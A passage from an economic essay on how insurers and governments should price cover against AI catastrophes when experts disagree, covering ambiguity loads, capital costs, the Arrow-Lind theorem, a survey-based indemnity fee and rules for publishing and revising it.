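For n policies that share an uncertain probability p:

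variance of claims = n × average of p(1 − p) + n² × variance of p

The first term is the variance from ordinary luck, and the second is the variance from the shared error. For the 1,000 houses, these are 12.29 and 56.25, so the total variance is 68.54 and the standard deviation is 8.3 claims. With an agreed probability of 1.25%, the standard deviation would be 3.5 claims.

| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation, agreed 1.25% | Standard deviation, either 0.5% or 2% |
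|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| 100,000 | 1,250 | 35 | 751 |

Selling more policies reduces the effect of luck on each policy, but not the effect of the error they all share. Under the 1-in-200 ruin constraint and 10% cost of capital used earlier, the load for ambiguity is $90 per house when the insurer covers 1,000 houses and still about $76 when it covers 100,000.

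This added correlation justifies a load only if variation in claims costs the insurer money. Hogarth and Kunreuther mention that it might, because bankruptcy is expensive and because the American tax code at the time could tax volatile profits more heavily. Dietz and Niehörster report Berger and Kunreuther's result that, for a risk-averse insurer that maximises expected utility, only this correlation can justify an ambiguity load.

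The first row of the table matters most for catastrophes. Shared error does not justify a load on a single all-or-nothing policy, such as the $10 billion one the five experts assessed, because the standard deviation is the same whether or not they agree.

The argument applies again if the insurer covers several developers. Suppose it sells $1 billion of cover to each of ten. The five experts' estimates, from 0.001% to 10%, apply to each developer, and the developers' losses are independent given the true probability. If the experts all agreed on 2.22%, the insurer would need enough capital for two claims. Because they disagree, it needs enough for three. The third billion costs $100 million a year, or $10 million a policy, compared with an expected loss of $22 million a policy. Even an insurer that doesn't dislike ambiguity would have to charge that extra $10 million.

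If all ten developers used the same underlying model and always failed together, the insurer would need $10 billion with or without the disagreement, so the ambiguity load would again be zero. Their cover would be far more expensive, but the increase would come from correlation that everyone agrees on.

Shared error also matters across years. If the insurer fixes the price of the original $10 billion policy for ten years and renews the full limit after each loss, the chance of two or more losses is 5.4% with the five experts' estimates and 2.0% if they all agree on 2.22%. An insurer that resets its price every year can avoid part of this problem, because after a first loss it could conclude that the highest estimate is probably right and charge more. Long fixed-price contracts should therefore carry a larger load than one-year contracts. The American insurers whom Cabantous and colleagues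 surveyed didn't price their 20-year contracts that way, so they probably weren't thinking of shared error.

### Staying solvent

A ruin constraint justifies a load whenever disagreement forces the insurer to hold more capital. According to Dietz and Niehörster, Berger and Kunreuther found that such a constraint explains the survey results better than expected utility does.

Berger and Kunreuther's demonstration used an extreme case, with a 90% chance that the probability of loss was zero and a 10% chance that it was one. With 1,000 houses and an agreed probability of 10%, an insurer would need capital for about 125 claims. In their case it would need capital for all 1,000, because there is a one in ten chance that every house is lost. Real disagreement is rarely this extreme, and the extra capital it requires can range from nothing to a great deal.

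The constraint also leaves open how to measure the chance of ruin when the experts disagree. An insurer that averages their estimates gets only the load that follows from shared error. If it uses the highest estimate, it will often hold more capital, but the constraint doesn't explain the extra, which comes from the insurer's caution. In the earlier flood example, this choice moved the price from $450 to $10,450 a house, and the insurer could truthfully say at either price that it has to stay solvent.

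A regulator can settle whether the load is justified by requiring the insurer to meet the limit under every accepted model. The insurer then faces a real cost, whatever its attitude to ambiguity, and has a good reason to pass it on. The regulator would still have to explain the requirement, perhaps by pointing out that policyholders can't judge for themselves whether an insurer will be able to pay.

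A limit that managers set for their own benefit is harder to defend. Kunreuther and colleagues cite work by the economists Greenwald and Stiglitz, who argue that insolvency badly damages managers' careers and that managers can't spread this risk as shareholders can. Managers may therefore charge customers more than the owners would want, partly to protect their own jobs.

The capital that a risk requires can also depend on who holds it. Bradley describes an insurer that considers three models of its losses and needs $10 million to keep its chance of ruin below 0.2%. A reinsurer that is neutral towards ambiguity uses only one of the models and needs $8 million. Bradley counts the cost of holding the extra $2 million, which is $200,000 a year at a 10% cost of capital, as a gain from passing the risk to the reinsurer. This is a real saving that benefits the customer if the reinsurer has examined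 the other two models and found them poor. If it hasn't examined them, the cover is cheaper because there is less capital to pay claims.

### Thin evidence and high stakes

Suppose you want to know the chance of rain tomorrow. You could just look up how often it rains at this time of year, or you could also consult weather models, recent measurements and a few meteorologists. Bradley points out that the extra work might leave you with the same probability, but you'd be entitled to more confidence in it. The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the weight of evidence, which supports that confidence, from the balance of evidence, which determines the probability.

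Bradley argues that insurers should price large policies more cautiously than small ones. To do so, he adds a premise from the decision theorist Brian Hill that the more is at stake, the more confidence you should require before acting. In one of Bradley's examples, an insurer chooses between insuring against hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Pakistan. If the best estimates are the same but much more evidence supports the hurricane figures, the insurer should ask a higher minimum price for earthquakes.

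A Bayesian represents all uncertainty with probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives. Bayesians would agree that the weight of evidence matters, but not that it should change this price. If you had to make one bet on rain at 30%, it would win equally often on average whether the 30% came from an almanac or a supercomputer. High stakes are also a reason to charge more, but an insurer that dislikes large losses already does so because of its capital or its aversion to risk, even when everyone agrees on the probability.

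For a Bayesian, the weight of evidence determines how much new data would change the probability. A single loss would raise the five experts' average from 2.22% to 9.1%, but would barely change a 2.22% estimate based on a thousand years of comparable records. Thin evidence is therefore a good reason to pay for research, avoid fixing the price for ten years, and check the estimate often. These measures are all useful for AI catastrophes, but they don't justify charging more for a one-year policy.

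That reply seems right if 2.22% is really the insurer's probability. But the figure came from weighting five people equally for lack of a better method, and Bradley's argument is most persuasive when the insurer doubts the average.

### What the customer may know

The reinsurers who refused risks when they suspected a missing fact may have had good reason to, even if they were not averse to ambiguity. Morris shows in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* that two people with different prior beliefs and some private information will each bet for or against an event if the odds are good enough, but will refuse both bets at odds in between. To an observer, these refusals look just like ambiguity aversion.

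The same thing can happen in insurance. Suppose developers each want $100 million of cover. Half have a 0.5% yearly probability of a claim, and the other half have a 2% probability. Each developer knows which half it is in, but the insurer doesn't. Developers will pay up to twice their expected loss. If the insurer charges the average expected loss of $1.25 million, the safer developers won't buy, because they will pay at most $1 million. The riskier ones will buy, and each will cost the insurer an average of $2 million a year. To break even, the insurer has to charge at least $2 million, which is 60% more than the average expected loss across all developers.

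The customers who actually buy have an expected loss of $2 million, so the 60% is not an ambiguity load. It would disappear if all developers had to buy, and would fall if the insurer could inspect them. Kunreuther and colleagues recommend inspections of underground storage tanks partly for this reason. The argument is also weaker if the customer can't estimate the risk any better than the insurer can. A developer may know about a worrying test result and still know no better than outside experts how likely a catastrophe is.

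Insurers can also lose money because of what their competitors believe. Hogarth and Kunreuther describe the "winner's curse", in which the insurer with the lowest estimate offers the lowest price, wins the business, and finds its estimate was too low. Suppose the true expected loss is $1 million and five insurers estimate it independently, each equally likely to get $800,000 or $1.2 million. At least one will almost certainly get $800,000. If they all charge their estimates, the winning price averages $812,500. To break even on average, they all need to charge about 1.23 times their estimates.

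That is close to the 1.25 that one of the surveyed actuaries called a "conf factor". But the numbers here are invented, and the right factor depends on the number of competitors and how much their estimates vary. It is 1 for an insurer with no competitors. It is also 1 if all the insurers use the same published estimates, as they might for AI catastrophes, because then no insurer can win business by making a mistake that the others avoided.

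### The case for using only the average

The Bayesian objection to an ambiguity load goes back to L. J. Savage, who proved that anyone whose choices satisfy his axioms behaves as if they had one definite probability for every event and maximised expected utility. Two insurers that satisfy the axioms and have the same average probability, finances and attitude to risk must therefore charge the same price to cover a single event that either happens or doesn't, however much their experts disagree.

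In Ellsberg's problem, people break the sure-thing principle, the axiom that if two options give the same result in some circumstance, that result shouldn't affect which one you prefer. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The ambiguity aversion literature* that treating these choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would find absurd, such as turning down information or being swayed by money already spent.

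Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, works through one of their examples. An urn holds 30 black balls and 60 others, which are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Someone will draw one ball, and you can win $10 in one of two ways:

- If you bet on "red or yellow", you have exactly 60 winning balls out of 90.
- If you bet on "black or yellow", you have between 30 and 90 winning balls.

A person who judges each bet by its worst case will choose "red or yellow" over "black or yellow", because "red or yellow" is sure to give a two-thirds chance of winning. Suppose someone offers to reveal for free, before the person chooses, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the choice is between black and red. There may be no red balls at all, while black has at least a one in three chance, so this person will now bet on black.

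But choosing black after that news amounts to betting on "black or yellow" from the start, which the person thought was the worse bet. Anyone who foresees the switch will prefer not to hear the news. Similarly, an insurer that priced on the worst case might turn down a free safety test because it expected to react to the result in a way it now thinks is wrong.

Siniscalchi replies that the person in the example turns down the news because hearing it means giving up a commitment to bet on red, not because they dislike information. If they could commit to that bet in advance, the news would do them no harm. Giving up information to keep a commitment is an ordinary trade-off. In a modified version of the example, the news would help someone who could commit, but the inability to commit exactly cancels its value.

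More generally, Siniscalchi argues that a theory can have only two of three attractive features: it allows any attitude to ambiguity, it has people always carry out their original plans, and it has them judge each choice only by what may still happen. Expected utility gives up the first. If a theory gives up the last instead, people stick to their plans, but money they have already spent can change what they do next. Siniscalchi has misgivings about that option too, but thinks the choice of which feature to give up is a matter of taste.

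This is a good defence for someone choosing bets with their own money. An insurer can go further, because it can often commit in advance. Before a safety test, it can write down how each result will change the price, and then accept the test without worrying about how it will react to the result.

*Economics and Philosophy* published Al-Najjar and Weinstein's paper in a 2009 special issue with several replies. One reply, *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009), argues that rational beliefs need support from evidence as well as consistency. A person can satisfy all of Savage's axioms while being certain that smoking is harmless. The paper also argues that in some situations no available choice is both consistent and well supported.

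One example from Gilboa and colleagues is a government deciding whether to go to war with a country that may be developing nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about the probability, and the best decision at 90% would differ from the best decision at 20%. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to pick 90% just to have a number and then act on it. They suggest either keeping to a default, which here is peace, or openly choosing caution by planning for the worst case. They admit that neither option is perfectly rational.

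An insurer's default is not to sell the policy, so this argument supports a refusal at least as well as it supports a load. It also applies beyond single probabilities to pricing on the worst case, which is more cautious but rests on no more evidence. If it is arbitrary to choose 2.22% because five people happened to be on the panel, it is just as arbitrary to choose 10% because one of them gave the highest answer.

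In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) call a decision objectively rational if you can convince others that you are right to make it, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince you that you are wrong. Siniscalchi's defence shows that a load can be subjectively rational. That may be enough for an investor who turns down a bond, but it isn't enough for a premium setter whose customers have nowhere else to go, because "I have thought about it and I still don't like ambiguity" gives those customers no reason to pay.

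### Who gets to be an expert

Some of these arguments assume that the premium setter already knows which estimates to take seriously. Bradley complains that most theorists don't even say whether that choice should depend on the evidence or on the decision maker's attitude. There can be many estimates to choose from. Bradley cites a report that a Florida commission's 2007 assessment used 972 hurricane models, while one leading modelling firm used 13 for its preferred forecast.

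The arithmetic mean has the same problem as the worst case. Adding a sixth expert whose estimate was 20% would double the worst-case price and more than double the mean expected loss, from $222 million to $519 million.

The two methods do differ if the sixth expert gives a reassuring estimate, such as 0.001%. The mean then falls to $185 million, but the worst case stays at $1 billion. Under a worst-case rule, another expert's estimate can raise the price but never lower it. A developer that paid for ten careful studies, all favourable, would get no discount unless the premium setter could discard the old 10% estimate. An insurer using such a rule therefore needs a procedure for removing experts as well as adding them.

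### Charging for the same doubt several times

Actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers all tend to charge more when experts disagree, so one policy can carry three loads for the same doubt. The reinsurer's caution can also make the underwriter's seem more legitimate.

Suppose the expected loss is $100 million, and the reinsurer takes the whole risk for $125 million, adding 25% because of the disagreement. If the actuary and the underwriter each add another 25% for the same reason, the customer pays about $195 million. Each of the three might consider their own adjustment modest, but together they almost double the price. Because the reinsurer already bears the whole risk, the customer gets nothing in return for the other two adjustments.

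Fear of blame may make overpricing more likely. Hogarth and Kunreuther suggest that actuaries raise the price of an ambiguous risk partly to make their recommendations acceptable to underwriters. An actuary or underwriter who set a low price for an AI policy that later cost the insurer $10 billion would have to explain that decision, whereas few people would ask about a policy that was too expensive to sell.

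We don't know how often insurers actually charge more than once for the same ambiguity, because the surveys asked each group separately about imaginary risks and didn't follow one policy through all three. Some underwriters may notice the actuary's load and add nothing further. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest a simple way to find out: actuaries tell underwriters what they have added for ambiguity, and underwriters record their own additions so that the company can examine them.

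### Tests for a principled load

The arguments and objections suggest four things to check about any ambiguity load:

- **It has a stated reason.** The insurer can name the cost that the load covers, such as a third billion of capital. If the load reflects only its dislike of ambiguity, it admits this.
- **It is applied once.** Nobody else in the chain has already charged for the same doubt. An expert's high estimate can affect both the expected loss and the capital, because claims and capital are different costs.
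- **The rule comes first.** The insurer chooses the rule, the weights and the way to admit or remove experts before it sees the estimates. This also gives it the commitment that the person with the urn lacked.
- **It falls when the evidence improves.** If the experts come to agree and their average stays the same, the load shrinks. The whole price may still rise if new research shows that the risk is higher than anyone thought.

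A 25% multiplier does badly on most of these. The actuaries who used multipliers didn't explain their size, although the winner's curse could justify it in a competitive market. Shared error doesn't justify using the same percentage for every risk, because the load it justifies is 7% of the expected loss for the 1,000 houses, 45% for the ten developers and zero for the $10 billion policy. Anyone in the chain can also apply the multiplier again without the next person noticing.

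A multiplier's main advantage is that it is easy to fix in advance. But it fails the last test, because it stays at 25% even when the experts' estimates converge.

The α-maxmin capital rule of Dietz and Walker does better when there are many separate policies. It bases the load on the cost of capital, and the experts' disagreement doesn't also inflate the expected loss. With α at 1, the load for the 1,000 houses is $100 each if the experts' estimates are 0.5% and 2%. If better evidence moves the estimates to 1% and 1.5%, with the same average, the load falls to $40. The insurer would still have to justify an α of 1 and say beforehand whether it averages probabilities or losses.

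The rule works much less well for the single $10 billion policy. With α at 0.5, averaging probabilities produces no load, and averaging losses produces a $500 million discount that disappears once the experts agree. In the second case, better evidence with the same average would raise the price of the cover, which fails the last test.

The ten developers are a better case for a charge. Their insurer could bill each of them separately for $22 million in expected claims, $20 million for the capital it would need if the experts agreed, and $10 million for the extra capital it needs because they don't. The last item would disappear if the experts all agreed on 2.22%. If the insurer then multiplied the total by 1.25, each developer would pay another $13 million and could reasonably ask what it was for.

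## Setting and revising the charge when a government is the insurer

A private insurer would charge each of the ten developers $52 million a year, of which $30 million pays for capital. A government could charge each little more than the $22 million in expected claims, because it doesn't have to hold capital in advance. It can borrow after a loss and repay the debt from taxes.

Plans for public reinsurance of natural disasters rest on the same argument. *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer* (Collier, Keys and Mulder, 2026) calls for a federal body, US Re, to reinsure American home insurers against the most extreme weather. An interview in Federal News Network's *Managing disaster risk has gotten so costly it may require government help* (2026) separates the cost of the risk to a particular house from the cost of keeping billions of dollars ready for a catastrophe. A government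 reinsurer would lower only the cost of keeping the money ready, so the riskiest houses would still cost the most to insure. The environmental group NRDC considers this important in *A Federal Reinsurer Could Help*.

Most of a private insurer's other reasons for adding a load are also weaker for a government. A government with no competitors can't suffer the winner's curse, and if cover is compulsory, the safer developers can't opt out. An error shared across many policies still makes bad years worse, but that justifies a load only if bad years are costly for the government. Officials may fear blame for a low price as much as underwriters do, but that fear doesn't justify charging developers more.

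### Spreading a loss over taxpayers

In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government should ignore risk when it evaluates a public investment and look only at the expected result. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes their explanation that this conclusion depends on the government dividing the risk of each project among a large number of people, not on its having many projects whose outcomes average out.

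If n taxpayers share a loss equally, each person's share shrinks in proportion to n, but the cost of bearing the risk shrinks in proportion to n². Adding up over all n people gives:

total cost of risk ≈ r × variance of the loss ÷ 2n

Here r measures how much each person dislikes risk. Suppose the government indemnifies a developer for $10 billion, the chance of a claim is 2.22%, and 160 million taxpayers each have $80,000 a year to spend. Suppose also that their relative risk aversion is 3, as in *The welfare cost of ignoring the beta* (Gollier, 2023). At that value, an extra dollar is worth 37% more to someone whose spending has fallen by 10%. A claim would cost each taxpayer $62.50, and the total cost of the risk would be about $255,000 a year. That is 0.1% of the $222 million expected loss, whereas a private insurer would need $1 billion a year for capital.

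The experts' disagreement doesn't change the variance of a single all-or-nothing claim, so by Arrow and Lind's argument the government should charge $222 million with no meaningful load.

The argument fails for losses that are large relative to the economy, because each taxpayer's share is no longer small. The next table uses the same taxpayers and a 0.1% chance of a loss.

| Size of the loss | Share per taxpayer | Expected loss per taxpayer | What each would pay to avoid the risk | Ratio |
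|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $62.50 | 6 cents | 6 cents | 1.0 |
| $1 trillion | $6,250 | $6.25 | $7.07 | 1.1 |
| $5 trillion | $31,250 | $31.25 | $68 | 2.2 |
| $10 trillion | $62,500 | $62.50 | $784 | 12.5 |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, puts the direct health losses from COVID-19 above $10 trillion for the United States alone. Private contracts can't help much with such losses. In a model by the economist Shavell, people who can freely share risks get no cover against a single flood that hits everyone, because there is nobody unaffected to pay them.

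The table also shows that disagreement can justify a load even for a government that is indifferent to ambiguity. Suppose the experts agree on the 0.1% probability, but half expect $10 trillion in damage and half expect almost nothing. The average estimate is $5 trillion, so the expected loss is still $31.25 per taxpayer. But each taxpayer would pay $395 to avoid the risk, compared with $68 if all the experts agreed on $5 trillion.

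Correlation between the loss and the wider economy is another problem, even for small claims. Gollier points out that Arrow and Lind assumed a project's returns are independent of the rest of national income. Losses from an AI disaster probably wouldn't be. Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off a slowdown. Suppose the $10 billion claim arrives in a year when everyone's spending is down by 10%. Each dollar the government takes in tax is then worth 37% more to the taxpayer, so the government should add 37%, or $83 million, to the expected loss. Arrow (1996), in *The Theory of Risk-Bearing*, makes the related point that in ideal insurance markets, premiums depend on the total damage in a given state of the world and not on who suffers it.

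That $83 million is a charge for bad timing, not an ambiguity load, because it would be the same if all five experts agreed on 2.22%.

Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, conclude that the theorem applies only in very restricted circumstances. It fails for costs that fall on a small group, and for effects that each person experiences in full however many others are affected. A pandemic has both problems, and although the government can spread the cost of compensation over all taxpayers, the loss of life still falls on those who die.

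### Trout's indemnity programme

In 2024 Cristian Trout, who now works at an insurance start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), proposed that the state insure AI developers against catastrophes that private insurers won't cover. The programme would work roughly like this:

1. The law requires developers to buy an indemnity from the government, which promises to pay for catastrophic harm.
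2. For each training run, the government surveys experts about the risk. The panel includes the developers themselves, because they know things that outsiders don't.
3. A scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum rewards experts for honest and careful answers.
4. The government turns the estimates into a fee for that run, so a developer can pay less by making its system safer.
5. The fees help to pay for safety research.

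The last step uses quadratic financing, in which research projects compete for donations from developers and the government tops up what each project receives. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. Four developers giving $1 million each would get a project $16 million, while one developer giving $4 million would get it only $4 million. Projects that help the whole industry therefore get the most public money.

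The scoring rule is the most unusual part. Normally you can reward forecasters by waiting to see what happens, but that would take centuries for a rare catastrophe. The psychologist Drazen Prelec published a method in 2004 that needs no outcome. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted:

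score for the answer = ln(actual share giving it ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is geometric. Experts also get a score for their predictions, which is highest (zero) if they predict the actual shares exactly:

score for the prediction = Σ actual share × ln(predicted share ÷ actual share)

Suppose we ask ten experts whether the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.1%. Seven say yes and expect 85% of the panel to agree with them. Three say no and expect 35% to agree with them.

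| | The seven who say "below 0.1%" | The three who say "0.1% or more" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 70% | 30% |
| Average predicted share | 78% | 19% |
| Score for the answer | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Total for each expert | −0.19 | 0.43 |

The three score better although they are in the minority, because their answer was more common than expected. If low scorers paid high scorers, the rule would cost the government nothing.

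Panel members can expect to score best by answering honestly, because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who privately thinks the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than the rest of the panel realises, and so expect a good score for stating it. But the proof assumes that the panel is large, that the other members are honest, and that everyone began with the same prior. The 2022 tournament showed that forecasters of AI risk did not begin with the same prior.

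Developers on the panel also have a stake in the answer. Suppose a developer joins the five experts, believes the risk is 1%, and reports 0.001% instead. The average falls from 2.02% to 1.85%, and the fee for $10 billion of cover falls by about $17 million a year. The scoring payments would have to be larger than that to keep the developer honest. It would be simpler to exclude each developer's estimate when setting its own fee, although a developer could then gain by exaggerating the risk of its competitors' models.

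### When honest experts still disagree

Even if the scoring rule works perfectly and the answers are honest, they can still disagree. The government still has to choose between a fee of $222 million and one of $10 million for the panel of five, and Trout's proposal has no rule for adding a load.

The method also works most naturally with a list of possible answers, so somebody has to divide the probabilities into bands. An expert who chooses "1% to 10%" might mean 5.5% (the ordinary midpoint) or 3.2% (the geometric midpoint). For $10 billion of cover, this expert's estimate of the expected loss would be $550 million in the first case and $316 million in the second.

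Without further evidence, it would be a mistake for the government to give more weight to the experts with higher scores. In the example, this would favour the three who think the risk is higher. Experts score higher when their opinions are surprisingly common and when they can predict what their colleagues think. Nobody knows whether experts who do this well are also better at predicting AI catastrophes.

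Trout has since moved towards private cover, and in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) prefers a law that requires a few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of catastrophe cover. They would buy it from a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or, failing that, from a pool that insurers must join. Trout acknowledges that pricing each company's risk would be very hard, but thinks a government agency would struggle too, since almost all the relevant expertise is in the AI industry.

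### Nuclear fees set by output

The United States already charges for indemnity against one kind of technological catastrophe, nuclear accidents, using a much cruder method than an expert survey. Nuclear operators pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a fee based on how much heat their reactor is allowed to produce. Under the NRC's *§ 140.7 Fees*, a licensee pays $30 a year per thousand kilowatts for an indemnity of $400 million to $500 million. The rate falls in steps to $6 for an indemnity below $100 million, and the minimum fee is $100.

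For a reactor with 3 million kilowatts of thermal capacity, $500 million of indemnity would cost $90,000 a year. If that fee equaled the expected annual loss, the chance of a total loss would be about 1 in 5,600 a year. The fee per dollar of indemnity is about the same at the top of every band.

The fee schedule is hard to justify as an estimate of risk. The indemnity is the statutory limit minus the private cover that the licensee must have, so when an operator has more private cover, the government pays only for rarer accidents. The operator's rate per dollar of indemnity should then fall, but it doesn't. The schedule also has no discount for a safer design or a better operator, and a plutonium plant pays $5,000 whatever its size.

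A comparable AI fee might depend on the computing power used in training. It would cost little to administer and be hard to dispute. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even crude premiums discourage developers from doing too much of a risky activity, because the premiums rise with the amount of activity. But two developers using the same computing power would pay the same fee even if only one had good safeguards.

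Nuclear risk also illustrates the danger of relying on a single official estimate. Trout reports that insurers in the 1970s put the frequency of serious incidents at about 1 in 400 reactor years, while the latest government report's estimate was 1 in 20,000. The insurers had the right order of magnitude. The arithmetic average of the two estimates, 1 in 784, would have been closer than the geometric average, 1 in 2,828. This is only one case, and Trout chose it to show that insurers can price such risks well.

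### Recent proposals for public AI cover

Most recent proposals have the government back private insurers rather than replace them. Trout and colleagues model theirs on the Price-Anderson Act, the law behind the nuclear fees. Private insurers cover the first $500 million or so of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. They suggest the government could ask AI developers for premium contributions in return for covering the top layer. They note that Price-Anderson has earned the government modest net revenue, whereas the terrorism programme is a plain subsidy and may have encouraged insured parties to take more risk.

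The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, also wants a layered federal backstop. Its *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends preparing the law now but building an incident database before authorising the backstop, because without loss data it would be "authorized in the dark". The paper discusses the layers and the event that would trigger payment, but not what the government should charge. It also describes Chinese guidelines of March 2026 that call for a national risk-reserve system to support insurance in priority sectors, including AI.

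Other proposals differ in how much they leave to the state. A law review article, *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, follows Price-Anderson and includes a pricing model. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argues for an industry mutual whose members would enforce standards and review each other's incidents. Dattani works at AIUC, which sells AI insurance.

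Layering saves the government money on ordinary accidents but leaves it to cover the largest catastrophes, about which forecasters disagree most. An incident database would help price the bottom layer long before it helped much with the top one.

Private quotes aren't a good guide to the top layer either. Insurers told Trout they might charge roughly 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. That is a loss multiple of 2.7 to 4.5 on the panel's average of 2.22%, but the quotes include capital costs that a government wouldn't have.

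### The fee as a tax on expected harm

A government may want the fee to make developers more careful as well as cover its claims. If developers don't pay for the harm they might cause, they will take too many risks and spend too little on safety. Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the expected harm.

For this purpose, the government has to count all the harm, not just the part it has agreed to pay for. Suppose a developer has assets of $20 billion, and its model has a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the courts can make the developer pay at most $20 billion, so its expected liability is only $2 million. The fee should be the other $98 million. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the US administration is now relying on legal liability to enforce AI safety, which leaves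 open who ends up paying. A fee that ignored this liability would charge developers twice for the harm they would already have to pay for in court.

Any load on top of the expected harm overcharges developers. Suppose a training run is worth $300 million to its developer and affects others only through the risk of a catastrophe, with an expected harm of $222 million. Society gains $78 million on average if the run goes ahead. A 50% load raises the fee to $333 million, so the developer cancels the run and society loses that gain.

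A percentage load also distorts spending on safety. Suppose a safeguard costs $120 million and would halve the expected harm, saving $111 million. It isn't worth buying, but a 50% load makes it look worthwhile, because the developer's fee would fall by $167 million. (You might welcome some overspending on safety, but then the real complaint is that the estimate of expected harm is too low.)

The tax should, however, include the extra charges for very large losses and for losses that coincide with a recession, because these charges reflect real costs to the public.

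The best reason to charge for disagreement itself is that waiting may resolve it. Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued for more caution about irreversible environmental damage when its costs are uncertain. Suppose a year of testing would reveal which of the five experts is right, but the delay would cost the developer $20 million. If the 10% expert is right, the expected harm is $1 billion and the developer should cancel the run. If any of the others is right, the run is worthwhile. Averaged over all five, waiting is worth $198 million and going ahead now is worth $78 million.

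Waiting is therefore worth $120 million more, entirely because the experts disagree. If they all agreed on 2.22% and could learn nothing from testing, delay would waste $20 million.

A developer that expects the government to revise the fee after the tests already has a reason to wait, even without a $120 million load on developers who won't. If it went ahead now, it would pay $222 million and keep $78 million. If it waited, it would pay whatever the tests justified and keep $198 million on average. A load is needed only if something undermines this incentive. For example, the developer may fear that a competitor will take its market during the year, or other companies may get much of the benefit of its tests. Both are plausible for AI, and Trout discusses both as reasons why developers invest too little in safety.

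A charge for releasing a model early also has to depend on how much people would learn about its dangers by waiting. If the only way to learn about them is to release the model, people would learn nothing from a year's delay, and the government might do better to require a small, closely monitored release.

### Who chooses the panel

A fee that depends on a survey gives everyone involved a reason to influence who takes part. If developers recruited five more experts who all said 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would halve to 1.11% and the expected loss would fall to $111 million. Officials who wanted to promote the industry could reduce it much more by finding a reason to drop the expert who said 10%. Officials who feared being blamed for a disaster could look for someone even more pessimistic.

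A load for disagreement makes this worse, because it gives people a reason to change the spread of estimates as well as the average. Suppose the government charged the highest estimate, as under the worst-case rule, and called everything above the mean a load. Adding the five friendly recruits would leave the total fee at $1 billion but raise the load from $778 million to $889 million. The developers could then complain that most of the fee was a penalty for uncertainty, although they had created part of that uncertainty themselves.

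Norway abandoned a risk adjustment partly for a similar reason. According to Gollier, from 1997 to 2012 it evaluated large public projects with discount rates between 3.5% and 8%, depending on how closely each project's returns followed the economy. A 2012 report warned that discretion in setting the rates could tempt people to choose assumptions that favoured interested parties, and recommended a single rate of 4%. Gollier thinks a single rate is a costly mistake because it ignores real differences in risk. A flat AI fee would also ignore such differences.

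The government can instead limit the discretion over who sits on the panel. A body that doesn't collect the fee could appoint members for fixed terms, with set numbers of seats for AI researchers, security specialists, forecasters and people who study industrial accidents. Developers could nominate some members, but not a majority. New members' estimates would count only from the next scheduled revision, and the government would publish the fee that the old panel's estimates would have produced.

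### Publishing and revising the charge

Before it collects the estimates, the government should announce which pooling method will set the fee and what any load is for. Afterwards it should publish the expected loss and the load separately, along with the results of the methods it didn't choose. For the $10 billion indemnity, with a 37% load because a claim would probably coincide with a recession, the notice might look like this:

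| Pooling method | Expected loss | Recession load | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (sets the fee) | $222 million | $83 million | $305 million |
| Trimmed mean | $37 million | $14 million | $51 million |
| Geometric mean or median | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million |
| Arithmetic mean without the highest estimate | $28 million | $10 million | $38 million |

The notice has no load for disagreement about the probability. If the government added one to discourage haste, it would need to list the load in its own column and explain what it expected to learn during the delay.

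A government that publishes four prices must say which row sets the fee, or officials could pick whichever price suits them. American guidance on regulation long required officials to report results using discount rates of both 3% and 7%, without saying which should decide the matter. Gollier describes how the first Trump administration used the 7% rate to help bring the official cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide down from about $50 to $1, though it also stopped counting damage outside the United States.

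AI changes too quickly to leave a fee unchanged for years. Revising it every six months would roughly match how often Anthropic publishes its risk reports. A serious incident, a model that crosses a published warning threshold, or the discovery that an expert misread the question should trigger an earlier revision. Another month without a serious incident is weak evidence and should wait for the next scheduled revision.

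Developers will want refunds when the estimates fall, and a careless refund rule could empty the fund. Suppose the government collects $222 million, later learns which of the five experts was right, and refunds any excess. If the 10% expert was right, the government keeps all $222 million, but expected claims are $1 billion. If one of the others was right, it keeps between $100,000 and $100 million. Averaged across the five experts, it keeps only $67 million, less than a third of the $222 million in average expected claims.

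To avoid this, the government could also demand more money when estimates rise, but a developer that suddenly owed another $778 million might not be able to pay. A better rule would revise only the part of the fee that covers the future. Suppose new evidence lowers the pooled estimate from 2.22% to 0.1% halfway through the year. Leaving aside the recession load, the developer has already paid $111 million for the remaining six months, which now cost only $5 million, so it gets $106 million back. If the estimate rises to 10% instead, the remaining six months cost $500 million, and the developer must pay the extra $389 million or stop using the model.

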